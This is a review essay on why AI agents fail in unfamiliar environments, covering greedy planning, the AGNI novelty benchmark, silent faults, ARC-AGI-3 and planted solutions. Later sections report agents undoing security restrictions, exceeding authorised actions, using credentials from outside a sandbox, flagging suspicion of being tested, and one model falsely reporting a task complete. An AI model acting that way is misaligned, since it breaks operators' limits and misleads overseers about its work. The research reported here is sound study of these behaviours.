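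Plans that looked good were not much more likely to work. An AI judge scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without access to what happened next, and the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Good plans may have failed in execution, as the "strong planner, weak executor" view would suggest, but it is just as possible that the judge could not recognise a good plan because it had no information about where anything was in the home.

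### When the first move is the mistake

Another group, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, put the fault in planning. They argue that an agent which reasons step by step follows a greedy policy, meaning that in each situation $s$ it takes the action $a$ that looks best at that moment:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat u(s,a)$ is a score for how good the action looks. Trouble arises if the score leaves out what the action will make impossible later. Suppose an agent has $1,000 to open a café, which needs a $300 permit and some coffee beans:

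```
Start with $1,000
├─ Buy beans in bulk for $900     looks like 8 out of 10
│    └─ can't afford the permit, café stays closed: worth 0
├─ Buy a neon sign for $800       looks like 6 out of 10
│    └─ can't afford the permit, café stays closed: worth 0
└─ Pay $300 for the permit        looks like 2 out of 10
     └─ buy a small bag of beans, café opens: worth 10
```

The greedy agent buys the beans, and after that it cannot open the café, however carefully it acts. Beam search, which keeps the best few partial plans instead of one, may not help. If it keeps two, it keeps the plans that start with the beans and the sign and drops the one that starts with the permit. Keeping three would work here, but it would fail if another purchase also looked better than the permit. An agent that also simulates the move after each purchase can see that the beans and the sign lead to dead ends, so it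 buys the permit.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the score ranks any action above another, there is an environment in which the greedy agent ends up with nothing, although a different choice would have been worth an arbitrarily large amount. They also prove that for any fixed beam width, there is an environment in which beam search drops the best plan at the first step.

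The main experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The links available to the agent always included a correct path, and every strategy used the same model and scoring. The researchers built traps, which are first moves that score well but lead to poor results.

| Strategy | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
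|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that controlled the agent's first move. The strategies being compared performed equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start with the correct move, and all of them failed when it was forced into the trap. In this setting, the difference between the strategies came from the first choice.

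FLARE is their remedy. Before each action, a model proposes a limited number of candidate moves, and the system simulates sequences that begin with them, by default three moves deep. A model scores whole sequences by comparing them with one another, and each score counts towards the value $Q$ of every move in its sequence. To decide which move to simulate next, the system picks the one with the highest value of

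$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation, $N(s,a)$ is the number that tried this move there, and $c$ sets how strongly the system favours moves it has rarely tried. The agent then takes only the single best next action, looks at the result and plans again. In the café, FLARE would buy the permit before deciding which beans to order.

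FLARE raised average accuracy across four models and two agent frameworks from 59.8% to 71.8% on the hardest of three question sets, and by 11 to 12 points on the other two. With FLARE, the small model Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o, which worked step by step, in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. Both models are now old, so the gains may not be the same size on current ones.

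The proofs that a greedy agent can fail badly don't show that a reasoning model is greedy. A model that writes "if I buy these beans I can't pay for the permit" is looking ahead. The paper's results on ALFWorld partly support this objection. A plain ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without an explicit search. Wang and colleagues say that this model partly looks ahead. If training can teach a model to look ahead, early commitment is a weakness of particular models, not of step-by-step reasoning in general.

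### How failures divided in one simulated workplace

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at CoreCraft, a fictional online retailer of computer parts, and assigned the failures to five levels of ability.

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Tool use | Nova 1 Pro was looking for customers in the gold loyalty tier and entered "gold" as a customer's ID number. |
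| Planning | Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium searched for orders using a product's name where the tool needed its ID, which they could have looked up first. |
| Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database had it as one word, and reported that the shop didn't carry the product. |
| Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the current year as 2025. |
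| Common sense | A customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 tried to rename the account. |

Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, and those in the middle failed at every level. Stronger models had largely mastered tool use and planning. Their remaining failures were mostly in groundedness and common sense, such as losing track of a fact or misunderstanding what the customer wanted. The description "strong planner, weak executor" therefore fits neither the weak models, which were poor at both planning and execution, nor the strong ones, which were usually good at both.

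Overall scores improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro completed 40%, and the best model, GPT-5.2 in December 2025, completed 61%. Ritchie and colleagues do not report what share of failures fell into each level and leave that count to future work.

The shift in failures also needs careful reading because failure counts can miss weaknesses. A model that enters "gold" as an ID number fails before its common sense is tested, so weak models may have poor common sense that their records don't show. The counts also leave out errors when the agent goes on to finish the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, once made up a customer's email address, got no result and then found the customer another way.

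### When a failure has a single cause

The surest way to assign a failure to one component is to replace that component, keep everything else the same and run the task again. Even this doesn't always identify a single cause. Suppose an agent writes a workable plan 60% of the time and, independently, executes well enough to complete a workable plan 50% of the time. It succeeds in 30% of attempts, fails only because of execution in another 30%, and fails only because of the plan in 20%. The remaining 20% fail for both reasons, so correcting only one fault would not have made them succeed. Someone who reads the failed runs will probably blame whichever fault is easier to see.

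Sinha and colleagues can attribute failures to execution because they supplied the plan. Wang and colleagues forced the agent to change its first move, so they can attribute failures to that move. Ritchie and colleagues classified failed runs without replacing either the plan or a move, so their labels are informed judgments. Some failures are hard to assign to either planning or execution. If an agent revises its plan after every step, a wrong step may be poor execution of the old plan or the first step of a bad new one. Luna's empty shift could mean that the agent never planned to check every day of the rota, or that it planned to and lost track.

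A failure may also come from the harness, the software around the model. According to Chen and colleagues, how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness is an unsolved problem. Changing the software around DeepSeek, while keeping the same model, raised its single-attempt score on ALFWorld from 48% to 84%. Before that change, an observer might have concluded that the model was bad at carrying out tasks.

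None of these experiments reproduces a first attempt in an unfamiliar place. The dictionary in the arithmetic task is complete and correct from the start, and in the database experiments the agent can find out where every move leads before making it. Looking ahead protects an agent only from consequences it can foresee, and friction is by definition what the plan leaves out. If the café agent doesn't know about the permit, it will simulate buying beans in bulk and opening the next morning, and so make the same mistake as the greedy agent. ALFWorld does hide things from the agent, but it has been public since 2020, so it may be in the models' training data.

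The most recent models in the four papers are the fairly small ones that Oota and colleagues used, so the results don't settle whether the leading systems of late 2026 still have the same weaknesses.

The CoreCraft tasks come closest to a first attempt in an unfamiliar environment, because a model could not have learned beforehand how "VortexLabs" was spelled in the database. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reasonable plan and carried out its searches correctly, but it accepted an empty result without questioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the result as unexpected and searched by product name instead.

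## When an unstated assumption about the environment is false

Every plan, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's search for "Vortex Labs", depends on facts that nobody has told the agent. An agent asked to save a report in the folder /workspace will normally write the file there. Nobody tells it that the folder accepts new files, because such folders almost always do. If the folder is read-only, the usual command fails, but the agent can still finish the job, for instance by restoring write access first.

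*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this folder to illustrate what it calls environmental novelty, a change that makes an assumption behind a working strategy false while the task stays the same and solvable. The agents in the paper work in a terminal, a text window in which people type commands to a computer. A terminal task consists of an instruction $I$, an environment $E$ (the files, tools, permissions and settings) and a grader $G$, a program that checks the result. The changed version replaces $E$ with a new environment $E'$ and keeps $I$ and $G$. A third version, the disclosed one, also adds a note to the instruction that describes the change without suggesting a remedy.

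If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are an agent's pass@1 on the original, changed and disclosed tasks, then the adaptation gap, the disclosure gain and the recovery fraction are

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

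If an agent solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones and 70% of the disclosed ones, its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points and its disclosure gain is 20 points, which makes its recovery fraction two-thirds. Because the gap is measured from the agent's score on the original tasks, it allows for general unreliability and comes close to measuring first-contact failures.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

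Random sabotage would make a poor test. Removing a tool that the agent never uses has no effect, and removing the only tool that can do the job makes the task impossible. Which changes matter depends on how agents solve the task, so Singh and colleagues start from successful runs. Their pipeline is AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection, and it uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a model:

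1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the runs and lists what they took for granted. The assumptions concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, and how commands behave.
3. It proposes changes that would each make one of these assumptions false, and the pipeline drops duplicates and unpromising ideas.
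4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. The adapted solution must pass the grader there, and the original reference solution must fail.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times without knowing what has changed. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show signs of adapting, and none may try to cheat the grader.

In one of the resulting tasks, the agent must start a server in the background and register a machine-learning model with it. GPT-5.5 had started the server with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a fake nohup that fails to launch the server. The real nohup is still on the disk, and the server also starts without it.

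### What seven models lost

The evaluation uses 345 pairs of tasks from three sets: 140 from ET-eval, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Seven models each attempted both versions of every task five times in the same harness. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
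| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

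Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. The size of the drop can mislead, because a model that solved few of the original tasks has few successes to lose. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3's 14-point drop was two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini's 29-point drop was less than two-fifths.

Scores on the original tasks did not reliably show which model would adapt better. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini was 1.8 points ahead of Kimi-2.6 before the change and 12.8 points behind after it. The order also reversed on TB-2, but on TB-Lite Kimi-2.6 was ahead both times. This is better evidence of uneven capabilities than any of the anecdotes about Luna, because the two models did about equally well when the environment suited the usual strategy, but one adapted much worse when it didn't.

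GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped ranks on ET-eval, but that comparison is less reliable because Grok ran without reasoning while GPT-OSS ran at its default reasoning setting. At its highest setting, GPT-OSS solved 35.3% of the changed tasks, about the same as Grok.

The size of the average gap depends partly on the researchers' choices. Singh and colleagues wrote AGNI's prompts to produce changes that would trip up a weaker or less careful agent, and to exclude those that one quick look would solve. They then selected a mix of tasks on which the change reduced a test model's performance slightly, moderately or greatly. The 30.7-point gap therefore measures the effect of changes designed to cause difficulty, not how much performance an agent loses in a typical new environment, where most folders will be writable. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all of them faced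 the same tasks.

GPT-5.5's role in building the tasks affects its score in both directions. The changes target its habits, which should lower its score, but the pipeline discards any task that it never solved, which raises its score. The other models could have avoided the altered component by working differently, but they rarely did. Between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on the changed tasks used the component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

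More reasoning helped some models. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the changed ET-eval tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Its score on the originals rose by only 9 points, so the gap between the two narrowed from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on the changed tasks but still had a gap of almost 49. Kimi-2.6 scored highest on the changed tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort. Even with reasoning switched off, it solved 65.5% of them, more than GPT-5.4-mini did at high effort, so the amount of reasoning can't fully explain why Kimi adapts better.

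### When someone tells the agent what changed

For the disclosed version of each task, a model was instructed to write a note of two to six sentences describing what was non-standard, without including a fix. For the server task, the note might explain that the server can't be started with nohup. Singh and colleagues report this test only on ET-eval, where the note closed 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. At the average rate, a model would regain about 22 points of the average 30.7-point gap and still lose about 9.

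So for most of the lost successes, the agents had the skills to complete the changed task. They could start a server without nohup once they knew nohup was the problem. The remaining loss looks more like missing ability, although a changed task may also need more steps.

A high recovery fraction shows that an agent can act on a correct diagnosis, but it does not show that the agent had only lacked information. The changed environment contained the same information as the note, and the next experiment shows that agents often saw signs of it. With the note, an agent does not have to work out which of the hundreds of facts about the computer matters, and it learns this before doing anything it would have to undo. Agents may be weaker at reaching the diagnosis than at acting on it.

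This suggests an easy precaution for anyone who knows the environment better than the agent does. A one-sentence note saying that the café's kitchen had no stove would probably have prevented the order of 120 eggs. But the person writing the note has to guess which facts the agent will get wrong, and AGNI's notes contained only the one relevant fact. Nobody can write such a note when the place is new to everyone involved.

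### From noticing a change to working around it

GPT-5.5 acted as a judge and labelled each turn of the runs on changed ET-eval tasks to show where agents went wrong. An agent *observes* a change when the terminal shows evidence of it. It *recognises* the change when it treats that evidence as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revises* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle. The last row of this table is the grader's verdict, not the judge's.

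| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Both models recognised the change about equally often, but the share of Grok's runs still on track fell by 25 points at diagnosis, another 8 at revision and 12 more before the end of the task. GPT-5.5 lost 6 points over the same three steps. Most of its failures probably came from the fifth of runs in which it never treated the evidence as unexpected. Grok would therefore benefit most from better diagnosis, and GPT-5.5 from flagging unexpected evidence more often.

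A model can detect a failure without finding its cause, as GPT-OSS-120B did in one attempt at a repair task. The task was to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, and AGNI had also added a setting that stops pip from searching for packages. In two attempts, the model restored pip and found that pip still couldn't install anything. In one, it read the configuration, removed the setting and tested the repair by installing a package. In the other, it attributed the failure to the Python version without checking and reported that the task was complete.

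GPT-5.5 also failed on changes that weaker models handled. One task was to count the lines in some log files that contained words such as ERROR. AGNI had stored the files in an unusual text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini identified the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files. In one run GPT-5.5 also identified the counts as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words did not occur.

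Repetition may explain part of the reversal between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6. GPT-5.4-mini retried a failed approach in 15.2% of its runs and Kimi in 18.1%, but after a retry, GPT-5.4-mini's next step was another retry half the time, compared with 6% for Kimi. In one attempt at the server task, GPT-5.4-mini kept issuing launch commands that used nohup and never got a server running, though in another it read the log and stopped using nohup. It also finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 20% of its runs, compared with 11% for Kimi. *STT-Arena* (2026), which tested models in surroundings that change partway through a task, similarly found that they often kept to the old plan and called the same tools again without first checking what had changed.

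Agents that diagnosed the change before revising succeeded more often than those that revised without diagnosing it. Kimi's success rate was 87% with a diagnosis and 50% without, and Grok's was 64% and 20%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis causes success, because some changes are presumably easier both to diagnose and to fix.

The stage labels have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 labelled both its own runs and those of the other models, and it could see the description of the change and the final grade, although it was instructed not to infer the stages from them. It could also record suspicion only when an agent's visible reasoning or commands showed it. Some mislabelling would probably not reverse the large differences between Grok and GPT-5.5, but the 0.6-point difference in recognition is too small to be meaningful.

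The tasks were also short, with one change each. An attempt could last at most 32 turns, and the models that adapted well needed 1.4 to 2.2 more turns than on the original task. In a new shop, several assumptions are likely to be false at once. On ET-eval, one change reduced average success to about 63% of its original level. If a second change had the same proportional effect, the two together would reduce success from 84% to about 34%, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether changes combine this way. Two changes could do more damage, for instance if each one hid the other.

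The grader also can't check whether an agent should have removed the obstacle. An administrator might have blocked pip's searches for security, or made a folder read-only to protect its contents, and an agent that undid either restriction would still pass. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by harmful or forbidden means, and recommend that evaluations examine its behaviour as well as its success. A deployed agent may do better to ask about a read-only folder than to unlock it, although AGNI's agents had nobody to ask.

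### Changes that give no error message

The fake nohup printed a refusal, but some faults look like normal results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it silently returned corrupted data. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly, so some of the apparent detection of silent faults may be a general tendency to raise doubts. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery rates were 37.15% lower for silent faults than for explicit errors.

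A command that fails silently can spoil a run long before an error appears. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent whose second step was to move into a project's folder. The command failed without any output, and the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then built a website in the wrong place. The first error appeared at step 23, when another command reported that the folder was not a project repository.

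Agents also rely on what people tell them, which can be false too. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the descriptions of tools by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making some of it false. The tasks remained solvable, and when information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They lost an average of 21.8% of their original scores on the benchmark about professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 26.4% on the one about using everyday software.

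Some of these models were newer than the ones AGNI tested, but they still had the problem. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores fell by 5.7% and 12.6%, and Claude Opus 5's fell by 15.8% and 11.6%. Original scores again did not reliably predict the size of the drop. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both originally scored 64.0 on the professional tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High's score fell by 15.5% and Qwen3.8-Max's by 43.1%.

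The two studies seem to disagree about how often models recognise a change. Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the altered version of a task it had solved. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about a value or an answer, whereas GPT-5.5 and Grok each recognised about 80% of AGNI's changes. Part of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues looked only at failures, while AGNI's figure includes successes. The type of change probably matters as well. In a small comparison using Hunyuan-3-High, false tool descriptions reduced success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one reduced it by about 5. A false description may be harder to notice because the tool still runs, whereas a missing tool soon causes an error.

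In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured agents' ability to notice problems separately from their ability to repair them. Agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games, a simulated online service and daily reports compiled from apps. They also wrote checks meant to flag trouble while the programs ran without the agents. The researchers then changed the environments. In a submarine game, one program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. After the change, the divers swam away and the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and the program kept failing without raising an alarm.

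In four of the five areas, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the submarine game. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 missed failures that they tested in that game and all 92 in the online service and the daily reports. The call itself may have been a hint, and Codex could practise in the changed environment before the final test, which an agent cannot do on its first attempt. Two weaker models rarely repaired the online service even when called.

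The original instructions for the game had not explained what the checks were for. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agents that only a broken check would call them back. The share of failures that new Codex programs missed then fell from 69% to 6% in the game, and from 95% to zero in the daily reports. Codex could already write good checks but had lacked this context. Three open models given the same paragraph for the daily reports still missed 84% to 100% of the failures.

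## Exploring an environment whose rules are unknown

In the experiments described so far, the agent was given a goal. The café agent, for example, had to stock a café, although it had too little information about the kitchen. Sometimes an agent must also find out what the goal is and which actions have any effect. The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of computer games without instructions.

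### A game without instructions

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, and then sees the new grid. Nothing moves while the player thinks. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a player needs only basic concepts, such as objects that persist and can collide. An AI model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

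In one game, s5i5, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or turns coloured parts of a mechanism. A player has to click cells and compare the grid before and after to work out which cell controls which part, and must also discover which arrangement completes the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing. One note, `14+=(59,11)`, apparently records that a click at that position lengthens the part with colour 14. Once Astra had worked out the controls, it could write plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`.

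The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. In the game ls20, a player who acts at random wins the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels combine the rules learned earlier with new ones. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra had a code interpreter and wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the patrols. It wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened, so that it could detect false assumptions.

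### Scoring an agent against people on their first try

The foundation recruited members of the public and gave them no instructions for the games either. Ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, and a typical person could still fail some games.

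The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. Thinking is free, but every action in the game counts. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), restarting a level counts as an action too. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and $a_l$ the agent's number. The level score $S_l$ and the game score $E$ are

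$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

An unfinished level scores zero, and caps stop an agent from making up for it by being very fast on other levels. An agent that completes three of five levels, using twice as many actions as people did, scores 25% on each of the three. Because later levels weigh more, its score for the game is 10%. The official test also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people did.

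### Nine months of results

ARC Prize tests leading models on 55 unpublished games. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. With five levels per game, an agent could earn that score by completing only the tutorial level of four games at human speed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, also cites this figure.

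| Result | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The March test carried each of the model's replies forward to its next turn, much like what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

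With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that an AI system able to solve the games would still need much more exploration than a person.

### Why the harness changes the score

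The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so they still fit into the model's input.

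ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every model plays under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The figures that circulated when Astra was launched compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

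OpenAI had already objected to the official test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and compacting its conversations let the model complete all six levels of one game. Without these settings, no leading model had got past the first. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning between moves, so by erasing a model's reasoning, the Standard harness arguably imposes a handicap that people never face.

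Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was switched off, so most of the gain in that setting probably came from keeping more of the conversation. On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model that cannot reason in private works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

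Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's top score relied on software unavailable to rival developers. Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% weakens that criticism because it shows that another company's model can gain as much from an adapter. For someone choosing between models, the Standard score is the fairer guide. The adapter score is a better indicator of how often a finished product would succeed, because it tests the model with the memory features its developer built for it. The gap of 30 to 48 points between the two scores also suggests that these models can work out the rules of a strange game but are much worse at writing notes that preserve what they have found.

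A harness can also help in one game and do nothing in another. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games that let the model search its own history with code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that models could perceive the grids well enough, and that harnesses built for known games don't reliably help in new ones.

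*DiG-bench* (2026), a test of whether models can discover a game's rules, includes a side experiment with five text games that imitate ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. People took fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original games, but they did not have this advantage on the text versions. The original games' grids may therefore have accounted for some of the models' inefficiency, although the text versions also left out some of the spatial puzzles.

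### Better exploration or a familiar format

The best Standard score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months, so a severe weakness on first attempts can shrink quickly. These gains came from newer models rather than repeated attempts.

In its March paper, the ARC Prize Foundation rejected the phrase "jagged intelligence" as imprecise. Like Karpathy, it tied models' abilities to areas where developers can check answers automatically, and it added that a model needs enough knowledge of the area. On this view, a developer could also get a high score by generating millions of games resembling the 25 public ones and training a model on them, without making the model better at exploring anything else.

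The foundation believes that something like this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is the code these puzzles use, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had evidently learned the code during training.

The unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3 use mostly different rules from the public ones, so Astra could not have succeeded just by memorising the public games. It might still have benefited from familiarity with such games, for instance that the first level teaches the controls and that every level has a solution. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from better exploration in general.

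Either way, a high score is weak evidence that an AI will do well in a new shop, where nobody has arranged the problems in order of difficulty. ARC Prize cautions that its games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, according to Faisal.

### Answers that agents see and ignore

Exploring also requires an agent to notice useful things that it was not looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions in the environment. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, calendars and other simulated apps by typing commands, the researchers added a command whose description stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

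The first two columns of the table give the range across gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning. An agent counted as seeing the solution if the file or command appeared in its output, and as using it if it typed a command that mentioned the solution. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b completed the task without and with the planted solution.

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it | Success of gpt-oss-120b |
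|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

The Terminal-Bench results are less extreme than the paper's title suggests, because the rate of use includes runs in which the agent never saw the file. When the agent did see it, gpt-oss-120b used the solution 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

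More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the file in 11% of runs at low effort and 37% at high effort. On SWE-bench, agents given a dedicated tool for editing files completed more tasks but used the planted solution less often. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool fall back on routines they learned in training and spend less time examining their surroundings. Three attempts to train agents to pay more attention to what they found did not work.

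### Inattention or good conduct

Ignoring a planted answer might be right. A student who finds the answer key in an exam room should leave it alone, and developers want agents to behave similarly. OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

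Engländer and colleagues tested part of this objection. They used GLM-4.7 to judge what the agents wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. For every model and benchmark, agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. In most of the others, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and carried on.

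The judge had no separate category for agents that considered using the solution to be cheating, and it could not detect a trained reluctance that didn't show in an agent's reasoning. But other evidence suggests that reluctance to cheat explains little of why agents neglected the solution on Terminal-Bench. The standard prompt told agents to investigate all the files they discovered, so they were required to open it. An agent that avoided answer keys would also have had no reason to avoid a file called README.md, the usual name for a project's introduction. Yet when the researchers gave the solution that name, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as when it was called solution.sh.

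The good-conduct explanation is harder to rule out on AppWorld, because the command openly offered the answer and the researchers didn't repeat the README experiment there. The models tested are older than those at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 table, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

Newer evidence suggests that a model can explore well and still stay within limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which most tasks could be solved only by leaving a sandbox, the restricted area where the model was supposed to stay. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which has the highest Standard score on ARC-AGI-3. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned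 suspicions of a test more often than those of earlier Claude models, so its low rate here may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

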